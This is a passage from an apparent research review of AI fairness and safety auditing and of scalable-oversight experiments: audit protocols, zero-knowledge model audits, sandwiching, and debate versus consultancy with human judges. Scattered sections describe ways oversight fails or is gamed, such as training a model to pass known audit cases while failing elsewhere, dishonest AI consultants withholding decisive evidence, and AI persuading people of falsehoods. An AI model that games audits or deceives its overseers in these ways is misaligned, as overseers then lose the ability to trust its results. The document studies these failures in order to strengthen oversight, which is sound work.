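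The auditor must still decide how to measure the distance from parity. Recommendation rates of 40% for men and 30% for women differ by ten points, while rates of 4% and 3% differ by only one, but in both cases women are recommended three-quarters as often as men. Couteau and colleagues leave this choice open because it depends on the context.

### Why the auditor can label fewer cases than the developer

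Suppose a developer reports that its model gives harmful answers to 30% of a large set of hostile prompts. The auditor first decides that a figure within one percentage point of the true rate should pass, since the developer has only estimated that rate from a sample, and that a figure more than six points off should fail. Either verdict is acceptable for errors between one and six points. The difference between these two thresholds is the tolerance gap g, here five points, or 0.05.

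To measure a rate to within g, the developer labels about 1/g² cases, ignoring constants, because sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. For g = 0.05, that is 400 cases.

Catching a false total takes far fewer labels. If the developer's total for the 400 cases is five percentage points too low, at least 20 of its labels are wrong. An auditor who rechecks 20 labels at random has nearly a two in three chance of finding at least one of the wrong ones, and rechecking 60 raises the chance to about 95%. The auditor's share therefore grows only in proportion to 1/g, which is 20 cases here. Couteau and colleagues proved that neither share can shrink by more than a constant factor.

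The developer doesn't have to send all its labels. In the full protocol, the developer and the auditor halve the sample as Alice and Bob did, but the auditor picks each half at random and repeats the process many times, labelling one case each time.

With a 5% chance of a wrong verdict, the bounds behind the simple recheck give about 14,000 labels for the developer and 300 for the auditor. An auditor working alone would need about 3,000.

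The method no longer saves labels when the harm should almost never happen. If the developer claims a rate of zero, the auditor can label 60 random answers and reject the claim if any is harmful, which catches a true rate above 5% about 95% of the time. Catching a rate above 0.1% as reliably takes about 3,000 labels. The developer can't do much to reduce that number, because a dishonest developer wouldn't point out the harmful answers. Like the protocol of Li and colleagues, the method therefore suits fairness comparisons better than claims that a model is almost never dangerous.

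### Why the auditor still has to collect fresh cases

A dishonest developer could also choose 400 cases on which its model behaves well, so an auditor checking behaviour on a real population has to draw the cases. Couteau and colleagues proved that, for rates well away from 0% and 100%, the auditor needs about 1/g² fresh cases, however long they question the developer. They considered two populations whose true rates differ by 2g. A dishonest developer with the second population can behave exactly as an honest one would with the first, so only the auditor's own draws can reveal the difference, and a small number of draws won't. An auditor might label only 20 résumés but would still have to collect 400, and collecting real applications may be harder than labelling them.

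Small groups require even more labels. If older women make up 5% of applicants, a one-point error in the share of applicants who are both older women and recommended becomes an error of about 20 points in older women's recommendation rate. Keeping that error to five points means tightening g to 0.0025, which raises the number of labels the auditor needs from 20 to 400. An auditor who can sample older women directly avoids this increase.

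Synthetic cases take less work to audit. If a public program generates résumés from random numbers, the auditor only has to generate the few résumés it checks. The parties can take the random numbers from a lottery drawn after they have fixed the model, the program and the labelling rules. The developer then labels one public set, and any number of auditors can check claims about it.

However, the result holds only for the generated population. Suppose the probability of any event differs by at most one percentage point between the real and generated populations. An overall rate can then be off by at most one point, but for a group that makes up 5% of the generated cases, the bound on the error in its rate is 50 points. The protocol does not test how close the two populations are.

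### When the developer and the auditor label differently

The analysis so far assumes that the developer and the auditor give every case the same label, but with human labels they will sometimes disagree. Couteau and colleagues write κ for the average disagreement between them, which for yes-or-no labels is the share of cases they label differently. This disagreement can make an honest developer's figure look wrong by up to κ and a false one look closer to the truth by the same amount, so the tolerance gap shrinks from g to g − 2κ.

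The auditor can no longer reject at the first mismatch, because honest developers produce mismatches too. At g = 0.05 and κ = 0.01, an honest developer's labels differ from the auditor's about 1% of the time, while the labels of a developer reporting a false total must differ at least about 4% of the time. The auditor needs more checks to tell these rates apart. Ignoring constants, the developer labels 1/(g − 2κ)² cases and the auditor labels g/(g − 2κ)².

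| Disagreement κ | Remaining gap | Developer's labels | Auditor's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 400 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | about 1,100 | about 56 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 0.025 | 0 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The numbers from the proof are much larger. At κ = 0.01 and a 5% chance of error, its formulas give about 7,300 labels for the auditor, not many fewer than the roughly 8,200 an auditor working alone would need to resolve a three-point gap. A tighter analysis could probably lower the 7,300 figure, since telling a 1% rate from a 4% rate takes only about 300 labels.

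Couteau and colleagues proved that for yes-or-no labels, no protocol works once κ exceeds half of g, however many labels either side collects. The auditor's own labels are equally consistent with an honest developer whose true figure is κ higher and one whose true figure is κ lower, so a dishonest developer can pose as either. For example, if two reviewers disagree about one output in ten, an auditor can't reliably certify any figure with a tolerance gap below 20 percentage points.

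The auditor also has to know κ beforehand, because the protocol takes it as given. If the true disagreement is larger than assumed, the guarantee fails, possibly without any sign in the exchange.

This problem affects some fairness figures more than others. Demographic parity compares an assistant's recommendations, which are on record, so its κ should be close to zero. Equalized odds also requires a label for who would have done the job well, and a harm rate requires a label for what counts as harmful. Competent people disagree about these labels.

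A low κ doesn't mean that the labels are right. If the developer and the auditor both hire reviewers who are suspicious of career breaks, κ can be zero while the auditor certifies a figure that hides the assistant's bias. These proofs reduce the number of cases the auditor must label, but the auditor still needs the skill to label those cases correctly, and the developer's labels don't help with that. With fewer cases to check, an audit office that can't pay a virologist to read 3,000 answers may be able to pay one to read 300.

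### Other ways to make audits cheaper or harder to cheat

Couteau and colleagues assume that the developer can't change its model once it knows the audit cases. Cryptographers have worked on enforcing this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. In Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi's *OATH* (2024), a developer commits to one model, customers supply evidence of the queries they sent, and an auditor later checks a sample of the answers. The sample doesn't grow with the number of queries. The auditor learns whether the gap between two groups is below a threshold, but sees neither the model nor the customers' data. An earlier system, FairProof, took about four minutes per query for a network with 130 parameters. OATH's later checks take under ten seconds per query for a network with 42.5 million parameters, which is still far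 smaller than a large language model.

The audit cases also have to be independent of the model and its training data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a developer who knows the audit cases in advance can construct training data so that an honestly trained model passes on those cases and fails elsewhere. One model certified at over 99% accuracy scored below 30% on fresh cases from the same distribution. The cryptography worked as designed, but it only proved the model's results on the known cases. Six of nine published schemes were at least partly vulnerable. OATH, which shares an author with the paper, was not.

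Active query selection reduces the number of questions an auditor puts to the model. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BAFA, which trains two small models to reproduce the answers seen so far. One is trained to show the largest gap between groups that is consistent with those answers, and the other the smallest. BAFA then queries the audited model on the cases where the two differ most. The auditor chooses in advance which gap to measure, unlike with AI tools that search for unknown biases.

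On a hate-speech classifier that the researchers had deliberately given a large bias, BAFA needed 144 queries on average to estimate the gap to within 0.02, while a sample balanced across groups needed 5,956. On GPT-4.1-mini, which had a much smaller gap when matching biographies to occupations, BAFA needed 340 queries against 1,748, and its advantage shrank to 148 against 212 at a looser tolerance of 0.05. BAFA needs the correct label and group of every case before it starts, so it doesn't reduce the human judgment an audit requires. Hartmann and colleagues warn against reading its bounds as a guarantee that a system is fair.

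Auditors can also pool their results. Hospitals or employers may each hold too few cases, and privacy law may stop them sharing records. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), each auditor queries the model privately and shares four counts, the number of cases and the number of positive decisions in each of two groups. Adding up the counts gives the same demographic parity gap as one combined audit, but a dishonest auditor can invent counts. In one test, adding two dishonest auditors to 20 honest ones made a model with a gap of 23 points look fair.

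The defence spreads the audit over many rounds and gives less weight to any auditor whose new counts don't fit its own earlier ones. It never compares one auditor with another, so it doesn't penalise a hospital for having unusual patients. In tests, no moderately or very unfair model passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Verdicts on nearly fair models were the hardest to protect, since a small shift changes them. The dishonest auditors in these tests kept adjusting their numbers to cancel out the honest ones. One that reported the same false rates from the first round would presumably be harder to detect.

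The most obvious way to reduce the need for human labels is to have a language model label the answers and use people to measure its mistakes. Suppose an AI labeller accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If it accepts 70% of a model's answers, the model's true accuracy is (70 − 40) / (90 − 40), or 60%. People still have to label enough answers to estimate the 90% and the 40%. Dividing by the difference between those rates, here one half, also doubles any error in the numerator.

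Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested whether this saves human labels compared with checking a random sample directly. Eight models judged one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged model. The AI labeller reduced the number of human labels in six pairs on MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. These results overstate the savings because they leave out the extra labelling needed to find enough correct and wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking. The method did best when GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, whereas scalable oversight is meant for weaker judges checking stronger models.

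These questions had answer keys, which harm and fairness judgments often lack. Choi and colleagues use the same arithmetic to extend their correction to human labellers who make mistakes. If nobody knows how often the labellers are wrong, one human label per answer generally can't establish the true accuracy, however many answers they label.

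## How non-experts with AI help compare with experts

Sandwiching experiments directly measure how often non-experts with AI help are wrong by giving them questions that experts can answer. In the design Bowman and colleagues describe, the AI has most of the knowledge the task needs but doesn't use it reliably. The non-experts must get good answers from it without help from the experts, who only score the answers at the end.

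### What a good result would show

Suppose non-experts answer 60% of a set of exam questions correctly on their own and 90% with an AI, and experts score 90% without it. Julian Michael, in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, calls a result like this evidence that the same method would also help experts reach answers that no person could have reached or checked alone.

No sandwiching experiment can test that last step, because experts write the answer key. If the AI knew more than they did, some of its correct answers would contradict the key and count as mistakes, as with Manheim's cancer scan. The AI therefore has to be weaker than whoever wrote the key, but several specialists with plenty of time can together write a key good enough to test an AI that beats each of them individually. Some keys record facts instead of expert opinion, such as whether a patient later fell ill or whether a program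 verified a proof. An experimenter with a key like that could test how well people judge superhuman work, but only on questions that people can already settle without scalable oversight.

Even if AI help worked for non-experts in every experiment, it might not work for experts. An AI that experts can still beat may be worse at lying than a stronger one. Non-experts are also learning things that people have already explained many times, often in textbooks that the AI was trained on. An AI explaining a new discovery to experts would have no such explanations to copy.

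Bowman and colleagues ultimately want a method that people can carry out correctly on the first attempt, without expert feedback. To use it, non-experts would have to know whether they are right, so the experiments need to measure their confidence as well as their accuracy.

### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version of the design in 2022. Participants could chat with the AI but couldn't retrain it, and published answer keys replaced live experts. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and the other from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Every question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

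The AI was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, weak by current standards. The researchers counted only four of the five people in each group. The fifth did far better alone than the AI did, scoring 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories, and so didn't qualify as a non-expert for the study's purposes.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
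| The AI alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| The AI alone, with the best prompting tried | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the AI, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90% | 94% |

The participants scored about ten points higher than the AI at its best, so they were improving on its answers rather than just accepting them. They learned to rely on it for facts but to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked it about each of the four options in a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between so that any contradictions would show up.

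On the exam questions, the AI's help closed a little over half of the gap between one person and the experts. The researchers made the task easier than real oversight by revealing the correct answer after every question, which nobody can do for an evaluator judging a new model. They revealed the answers so that participants could find out which strategies worked, and they doubt that anyone learned much about the subject matter, since the questions were so varied.

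Models have since passed the expert estimate on MMLU, so nobody could repeat that half of the experiment with a current model. The result is now mainly useful as evidence that ordinary people working with a knowledgeable but unreliable assistant can do better than either could alone.

### Debates about a story

QuALITY became the standard material for testing debate on human judges. The earliest results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for either the right answer or a wrong one, using up to three quotes as support. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents when their argument persuaded a judge to accept a right answer, and 50 cents when it persuaded a judge to accept a wrong one.

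The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers and could search the full story. On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, workers who saw only the story scored 68%. Those who also saw the quotes scored 73%, and those who saw both the quotes and the arguments scored 72%, so the arguments did not help. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had ignored the arguments because they found them misleading. Workers also favored answers simply for having more quotes, by about four percentage points per extra quote.

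Replies are central to debate, but those writers never replied to each other, so the same team hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments. The team also picked the 16 best judges from a trial round and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports that judges got about 75% right without the arguments and 72% with arguments and rebuttals, a difference small enough to be chance. Raising the penalty for wrong answers made the judges abstain more often but didn't make the arguments more useful.

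Michael and colleagues no longer showed judges the story, and they recruited better debaters, mostly from New York University's competitive debating team. Judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop. Judges were right 84% of the time in debates and 74% in consultancies, where a lone student had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend. The researchers estimated that people who had read the story would agree with the answer key only about 92.5% of the time.

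Consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, so quotes alone can't explain the ten-point difference. But consultants had no opponent. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, a dishonest consultant had kept the decisive passage from the judge, who didn't know what to ask for. In a debate, the other student could have quoted it. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, a mistake a better debater would make less often. A better dishonest debater might also lie more convincingly, so it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

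These judges did worse than their accuracy suggests. They reported a probability for each answer, and Michael and colleagues scored them by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right one, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1. Before the penalty for extra rounds, ending at 90% for the right answer scores about −0.15, and ending at 90% for the wrong answer scores about −3.3. The average was −0.89 for debates between students and −1.24 for student consultancies. So judges of student consultancies, although right three times out of four, would on average have scored higher by saying 50% at the start and stopping.

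When GPT-4 replaced the students, debate no longer did better than consultancy. Judges scored 78% with AI debaters and 80% with an AI consultant. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges in 2023, and they were right more often when the AI consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). GPT-4 also quoted less than half as much as the students and kept repeating the same passages.

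*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. At each turn the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another model chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. The researchers trained 30 people and kept 21 as judges, who received no feedback during the test. Without help, the judges chose the correct one of two answers 60% of the time. Their accuracy was 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. In earlier work, people who had read the stories scored 89% on a somewhat harder set of questions.

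Letting the judge ask questions made no difference to accuracy in these debates, which surprised the researchers because judges can use questions to steer debaters towards whatever is unclear. The judges' confidence did help predict their accuracy. When Khan and colleagues threw out every verdict on which the judge was less than 75% sure, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of those. An audit office could likewise accept confident verdicts from debates and send the rest to an expert. It would first need to check that its own judges are as well calibrated, since judges of the student debates were right only 88% of the time when they claimed to be at least 95% sure.

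Judges' access to the story may explain why the 2022 results were null and those of 2023 and 2024 were positive. Judges who could search the text already scored 75% and learned little from the arguments, while those who couldn't see it relied entirely on the debaters. This explanation is only plausible, because the later experiments also had longer exchanges and more capable debaters.

More recent work supports having an opponent. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate also beat consultancy on disputed factual claims, about which judges may already have opinions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined how language models persuade people when nobody argues the other side. People who started out unsure were as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of a truth. Only those already confident in the truth resisted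 the falsehood better. Language models were also more persuasive than human persuaders, and arguing for the truth helped them less than it helped humans.

### A story the judge can't see and a solution the judge can't follow

Most of these debate experiments used questions about stories, which are convenient because anyone who reads the story can answer them. Experimenters can therefore make an ordinary reader a non-expert by withholding the story. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters and judges differed only in access to information, so the judges did not lack any skill the task required.

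Quotes can remove much of the disadvantage of not having read the text. A judge who sees the passage that decides a question understands it as well as the debater does, but a few quotes may not be enough when the evidence is scattered through the story. The judges of the student debates still scored below the estimate for people who had read the whole text. The method also depends on software that checks each quote against the text and marks the genuine ones. Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only those quotes, explaining that without the check a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right.

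Someone without a biology degree who is judging whether a pathogen protocol would work can read the whole protocol but lacks the knowledge to evaluate it, so a debater who quotes an unusual step tells the judge nothing new. The debater would have to teach the judge enough biology to see why the step matters, and the judge would have to tell good teaching from bad.

In one half of Bowman and colleagues' experiment, participants answered questions about a story and could ask the assistant for a quote, then search the text for it. In the other half, participants answered exam questions without a textbook or web search, so they could only question the assistant further. Help from the AI raised accuracy in both halves, but it had opposite effects on calibration error, the average gap between how sure people were and how often they were right. With the AI, calibration error fell from 17 points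 to 7 on the story questions and rose from 6 to 12 on the exam questions.

The group votes on the exam questions were worse still. On 84 of the 100 questions, the four participants' combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct. At that confidence, about one of the 84 answers should have been wrong, and about 16 were. Eight people in two small groups are weak evidence, but the pattern is what one would expect if a knowledgeable assistant makes people feel like experts before they can check what it tells them.

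An evaluator with thousands of transcripts, or an auditor with 10,000 job applications, has too little time to read them all, like the reader with five minutes. Two AIs that have read the files can argue about whether a hiring assistant overlooked a licence that an applicant listed on page nine, and one of them can quote that page. Debate should work about as well in a safety evaluation or fairness audit as it does on stories, provided that someone trustworthy, rather than a vendor that wants to pass the audit, certifies the quotes.

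In place of quotes, Khan and colleagues suggest using trusted publications for scientific questions, simulators for mathematical ones and experimental data for physics. They add that a strong model may contain knowledge that it can't cite and that no particular tool could easily confirm. Experimental evidence is hard to get for pathogen evaluations because the decisive experiment is often too dangerous to run.

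In his 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman proposed moving from stories to GPQA to test oversight by judges who lack the relevant skill. GPQA's questions are written by people with doctoral-level training in chemistry, biology or physics. Specialists in the same subfield can answer them, but scientists from other fields struggle even with a search engine and tens of minutes. GPT-4 with search got only 39%, so Bowman expected a full demonstration with AI debaters to wait for better models. He also asked what would happen if the simplest argument for a correct answer were too complex for any judge, which no experiment on short stories can address.

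The models improved, but evidence of a benefit on questions beyond the judge's knowledge was slow to appear. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael reports that a DeepMind team got no positive results for debate on GPQA and MMLU, using weaker AI models as judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found a gain, even on the harder questions, when AI judges couldn't see the stories they were asked about. The rise from 57% to 75% that Bowman and colleagues' exam group achieved through ordinary chat therefore remains one of the more encouraging results for people who lack knowledge rather than access to the text.

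### Splitting the work among people who see one piece

Decomposition is meant for work that is too long for one person. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model summarised short stretches, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on up to a summary of the whole book. At each level, people compared two summaries after reading only the text the model had been given. Reading the whole novel would have made each comparison more than 50 times as expensive.

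For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries on a scale from one to seven. They filled the role of the experts in a sandwiching experiment. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, and more than 15% scored five. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but on average the model's summaries were much worse.

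Summaries of whole books were rated lower than summaries of any of the separate pieces. Each labeller checked a summary only against the text it was made from, which at later stages consisted of earlier summaries. Labellers at those stages could not recognise mistakes in the earlier summaries. For example, the model saw a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which somebody asks for a character's hand, and it reported a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but a labeller who saw only that passage could easily have agreed with the model.

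Wu and colleagues also describe a failure that involves no single mistake. A novelist may build up resentment between two characters through dozens of small details, each too minor for a chapter summary, so the final summary omits the main theme. Bias in a hiring assistant can be missed in the same way if each rejection has a defensible reason and people review them one at a time. An auditor can find the pattern by counting, as in the halving debate, but must first decide what to count.

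Current models can take in a whole novel at once, but the people checking them still need it in pieces.

Some of the earliest trials divided a task among several people. From September to November 2018, researchers had people write programs in relay. Each person worked on a problem for ten minutes, then handed the code and notes to somebody who had never seen it. *Solving math problems by relay* reports that the groups solved some of the problems but were less efficient than one person working alone. A participant commenting on the paper remembered sometimes opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spending the whole ten minutes reading. Progress came when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. One of the organisers concluded that the trial gave little evidence about decomposition in general, since the problems, the teams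 or the software could each have caused the poor results.

Ought, a research nonprofit, then tested whether people could check an expert's answer in pieces. Ought acknowledged in *What we do and why* (2019) that it hadn't yet shown this to work reliably, and that participants didn't discover good strategies by themselves. Its next experiment, by William Saunders and colleagues (Ought, 2020), used claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews. One person read the review and built an argument for a claim, true or false, out of smaller claims and quotes. A second reader added quotes that undermined it. Judges who hadn't read the review each rated one step, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

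The final analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. Judges performed at chance with the claim alone. Accuracy was 55% with no argument, 65% with quotes, and 69% with both quotes and smaller claims. These figures overstate the method's accuracy because the researchers chose the rules for combining ratings after seeing the data. Under other reasonable rules, accuracy with the fullest arguments was 59% or 55%, while rejecting every claim would have scored 51%.

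At the best setting, the judges caught 24 of the 25 false claims but also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. A safety evaluator might accept those false rejections when wrongly calling a system safe is far worse than a false alarm. The method would be of little use in a fairness audit if it led the auditor to reject more than half of all valid complaints or defences.

Many of the wrong verdicts came from cases where the relevant evidence wouldn't fit in a quote. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The review called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers, and the hints that they were adults were scattered across the page. The opposing reader could answer only with short quotes, and none was enough to refute the claim. Every quote in the argument for the false claim was genuine, so software that checks quotes against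 the text would have passed them all.

Ought's experiment shows that a step that looks small to the person who wrote it can still be hard for the person who has to judge it alone. The experiment is too small to show that decomposition fails with people. Ought later moved on to forecasting and to Elicit, a research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers.

### Expert keys that say where the error is

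Almost all of these experiments checked only whether the judge reached the right verdict. But a judge can reject a flawed solution for a bad reason, and such a judge will fail when the questions get harder. To fix this, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) built *FindTheFlaws*, five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language, with a further part on law and surgery. Each dataset contains long worked solutions, some correct and some flawed, and experts have recorded what the error is or where it occurs for most of the flawed ones.

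The researchers gave the solutions to leading models of 2024 and 2025 and, for some datasets, to human experts. On the medical exam questions, the best model almost always distinguished correct solutions from flawed ones, with an F1 score of 0.94. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and a perfect score means approving every correct solution and no flawed ones. A single clinician scored 0.55, and approving everything would have scored about 0.44, not far below the clinician. The model identified the actual error in 80% of the flawed solutions, compared with 34% for the clinician.

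Pooling experts made a large difference. On surgical questions, three clinicians voting together matched the best model at spotting flawed sentences and were about as good at explaining the flaws. The answer key for the medical exam questions also came from several clinicians. An individual clinician may therefore already perform worse than the AI. To keep the AI's accuracy between that of the non-experts and the answer key, experimenters now have to use pooled experts, harder questions or an older model.

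The ability to recognise a flawed answer was separate from the ability to identify the flaw. GPT-4o recognised flawed answers to GPQA questions about as well as stronger models did but was much worse at explaining what was wrong with them. The hardest task used arguments that reached the right conclusion about a computer program for the wrong reason. The best model identified the faulty reasoning 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the human experts. The experts agreed so little with one another that some of these cases may have no single right answer. Another AI model judged whether each explanation matched the expert's, which adds some error to all of these figures.

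Nothing in these solutions is hidden, so they are the right material for testing people who lack skill. Recchia and colleagues instead tested models and unaided experts, and they offer the datasets for others to use in trials of debate and similar methods. A trial with human judges could show whether debate leads a non-specialist to the real error in a surgical argument or merely to the right verdict. The difference matters in a pathogen evaluation, because an evaluator who rejects a protocol for a superficial fault may accept a later one that has the same real error without that fault.

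### The questions that experimenters leave out

To build an answer key, experimenters discard questions without agreed answers. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly and called unambiguous. In *FindTheFlaws*, expert annotators confirmed 222 of the 319 medical items as unambiguous and ready to use, and the evaluations left out the others.

The student debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment rated 10% of the supposedly correct answers as ambiguous and another 3% as wrong. Judges were told to pick the answer that the question's author had marked correct, so a debate about an ambiguous question became a debate about what the author had in mind. Michael and colleagues point out that this approach wouldn't carry over to real users, whose own situation and values determine what an ambiguous question means. They also warn that debate might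 work differently on political or ethical issues.

The filter removes more of a fairness audit than of a safety evaluation. It would keep a question about whether an applicant's file lists a licence, but it probably wouldn't keep one about whether a job advert's tone discourages older people, or many about whether an answer is offensive. Bowman and colleagues' participants found their assistant least reliable on this sort of question. When asked what a story's message was, it tended to invent details or build on very weak hints. High scores on the remaining questions are therefore weak evidence of how the same judges would do on the questions that auditors argue over.

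In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael proposes a version of sandwiching for such questions, which he calls specification sandwiching. A person states what they want from an AI system, talks it over with another AI that helps them work out what they really want and how to say it, and then writes a new statement. The answer key is the person's own later opinion of whether the new statement is better. Michael accepts that an AI could manipulate someone into approving a worse one, and says that researchers would have to learn when to trust such a change of mind. The method would also give each person a separate answer key, so two officials choosing between equal recommendation rates and equal error rates could both end up happier with their choices and still disagree.

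## Experiments on judges' prior beliefs and biases

The judges in the story experiments hadn't read the stories and had no opinions about them, but auditors usually have opinions about what they audit. A reviewer of a rejected applicant's file already has views on career breaks, and an evaluator reading transcripts about pathogens may already believe the model is harmless. Researchers have recently begun to test whether AI help can correct judges who start out wrong.

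### Believers and sceptics judging COVID-19 claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* surveyed 650 people in the United States and kept 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges had to decide whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles, so the researchers could score the judges' answers.

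Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating, spent three rounds with the AI, then gave a second verdict. GPT-4o played every advisor. It could cite web pages that the judges couldn't see, including misinformation.

| Judges | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
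| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved judges' accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Its lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges but 4.7 among sceptics, because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges kept the right answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 61% for sceptics. Perhaps sceptics were less inclined to believe an AI that contradicted them, though the experiments didn't test this.

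The 4.7-point lead among sceptics is not statistically significant. If debate and consultancy worked equally well for them, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five (p = 0.2), and researchers usually want that probability below one in twenty. The difference between the two groups' leads is not significant either (p = 0.13), so the experiment doesn't establish that debate helps mainstream believers more than sceptics.

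A bigger problem is that the debate judges were selected for quality and had already had practice. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This could account for part of debate's lead. The seven-point improvement is more reliable because it compares judges with themselves, but less careful judges might gain less.

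The sceptics also started out only slightly worse than the others, at about 61% against 64%. Their general views about the pandemic evidently had little effect on how they judged most of the specific claims, so the experiment includes fewer deeply mistaken judges than its design suggests.

Debate corrected fewer wrong first verdicts when judges were more confident. It corrected 62% when the judge's confidence was below 40 out of 100, 50% when it was between 40 and 70, and 33% when it was above 70. Consultancy corrected 42% in the most confident group, but the difference between the two methods there could easily be due to chance. Debate's advantage with confident judges was that it led them to abandon only 13% of their right answers, compared with 27% for consultancy.

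Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic, as measured by the Brier score. This score is the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome, so lower is better. Debate improved the average from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy, in which judges hear a single advisor, worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

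The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges on climate change. Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate change. The overall lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate change was presumably nearer 4.

The researchers also had GPT-4o imitate the human judges, giving it each person's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. These imitations were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the judge's profile and 77.3% when they didn't. The human judges were right after 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a profile after 69.8%. In debates, the imitations reached the same verdict as the human judges only 66% of the time. Two judges with those accuracies would agree about 61% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. An audit office therefore couldn't learn much about its reviewers' biases by simulating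 them.

### Weakly held mistakes about unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a cleaner experiment with 507 people. It used a between-subjects design, in which each person took part in only one condition, and each judged only one topic. Nobody could carry a lesson from one debate into the next, and the debate judges weren't a hand-picked subset of the consultancy judges. But each person supplies only one right or wrong verdict, so the experiment needs many people.

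The topics were ten scientific developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. A judge who believed that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft would probably also accept a false statement that in the 1970s the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger flight. In fact it banned such flights. The researchers arranged for about half the judges in each condition to start with the false general belief. Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the true statement, the false one or, in a debate, both.

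Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% (38 of 92) to 57.6% (53 of 92), while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The researchers compared the number of judges who switched from wrong to right with the number who switched the other way. After correction for multiple tests, chance alone would produce an imbalance this large about 3% of the time (p = 0.028).

Part of the debate group's gain comes from its low starting accuracy. The group happened to begin at 41%, about seven points below the 48.5% that human judges averaged before any help across the whole experiment. Each question had two options, so a group starting at 41% would drift back towards 50% if its members just guessed again. If 92 people guessed at random, 53 or more would be right about 9% of the time.

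Debate's advantage over consultancy is also uncertain. The final scores were nine points apart, and with groups this small, a gap of that size would arise by chance roughly one time in four. Reliably detecting a true nine-point difference would take about 500 judges per group, nearly as many as took part in the entire experiment. A significant gain in one group and no gain in the other does not show that the groups differ significantly.

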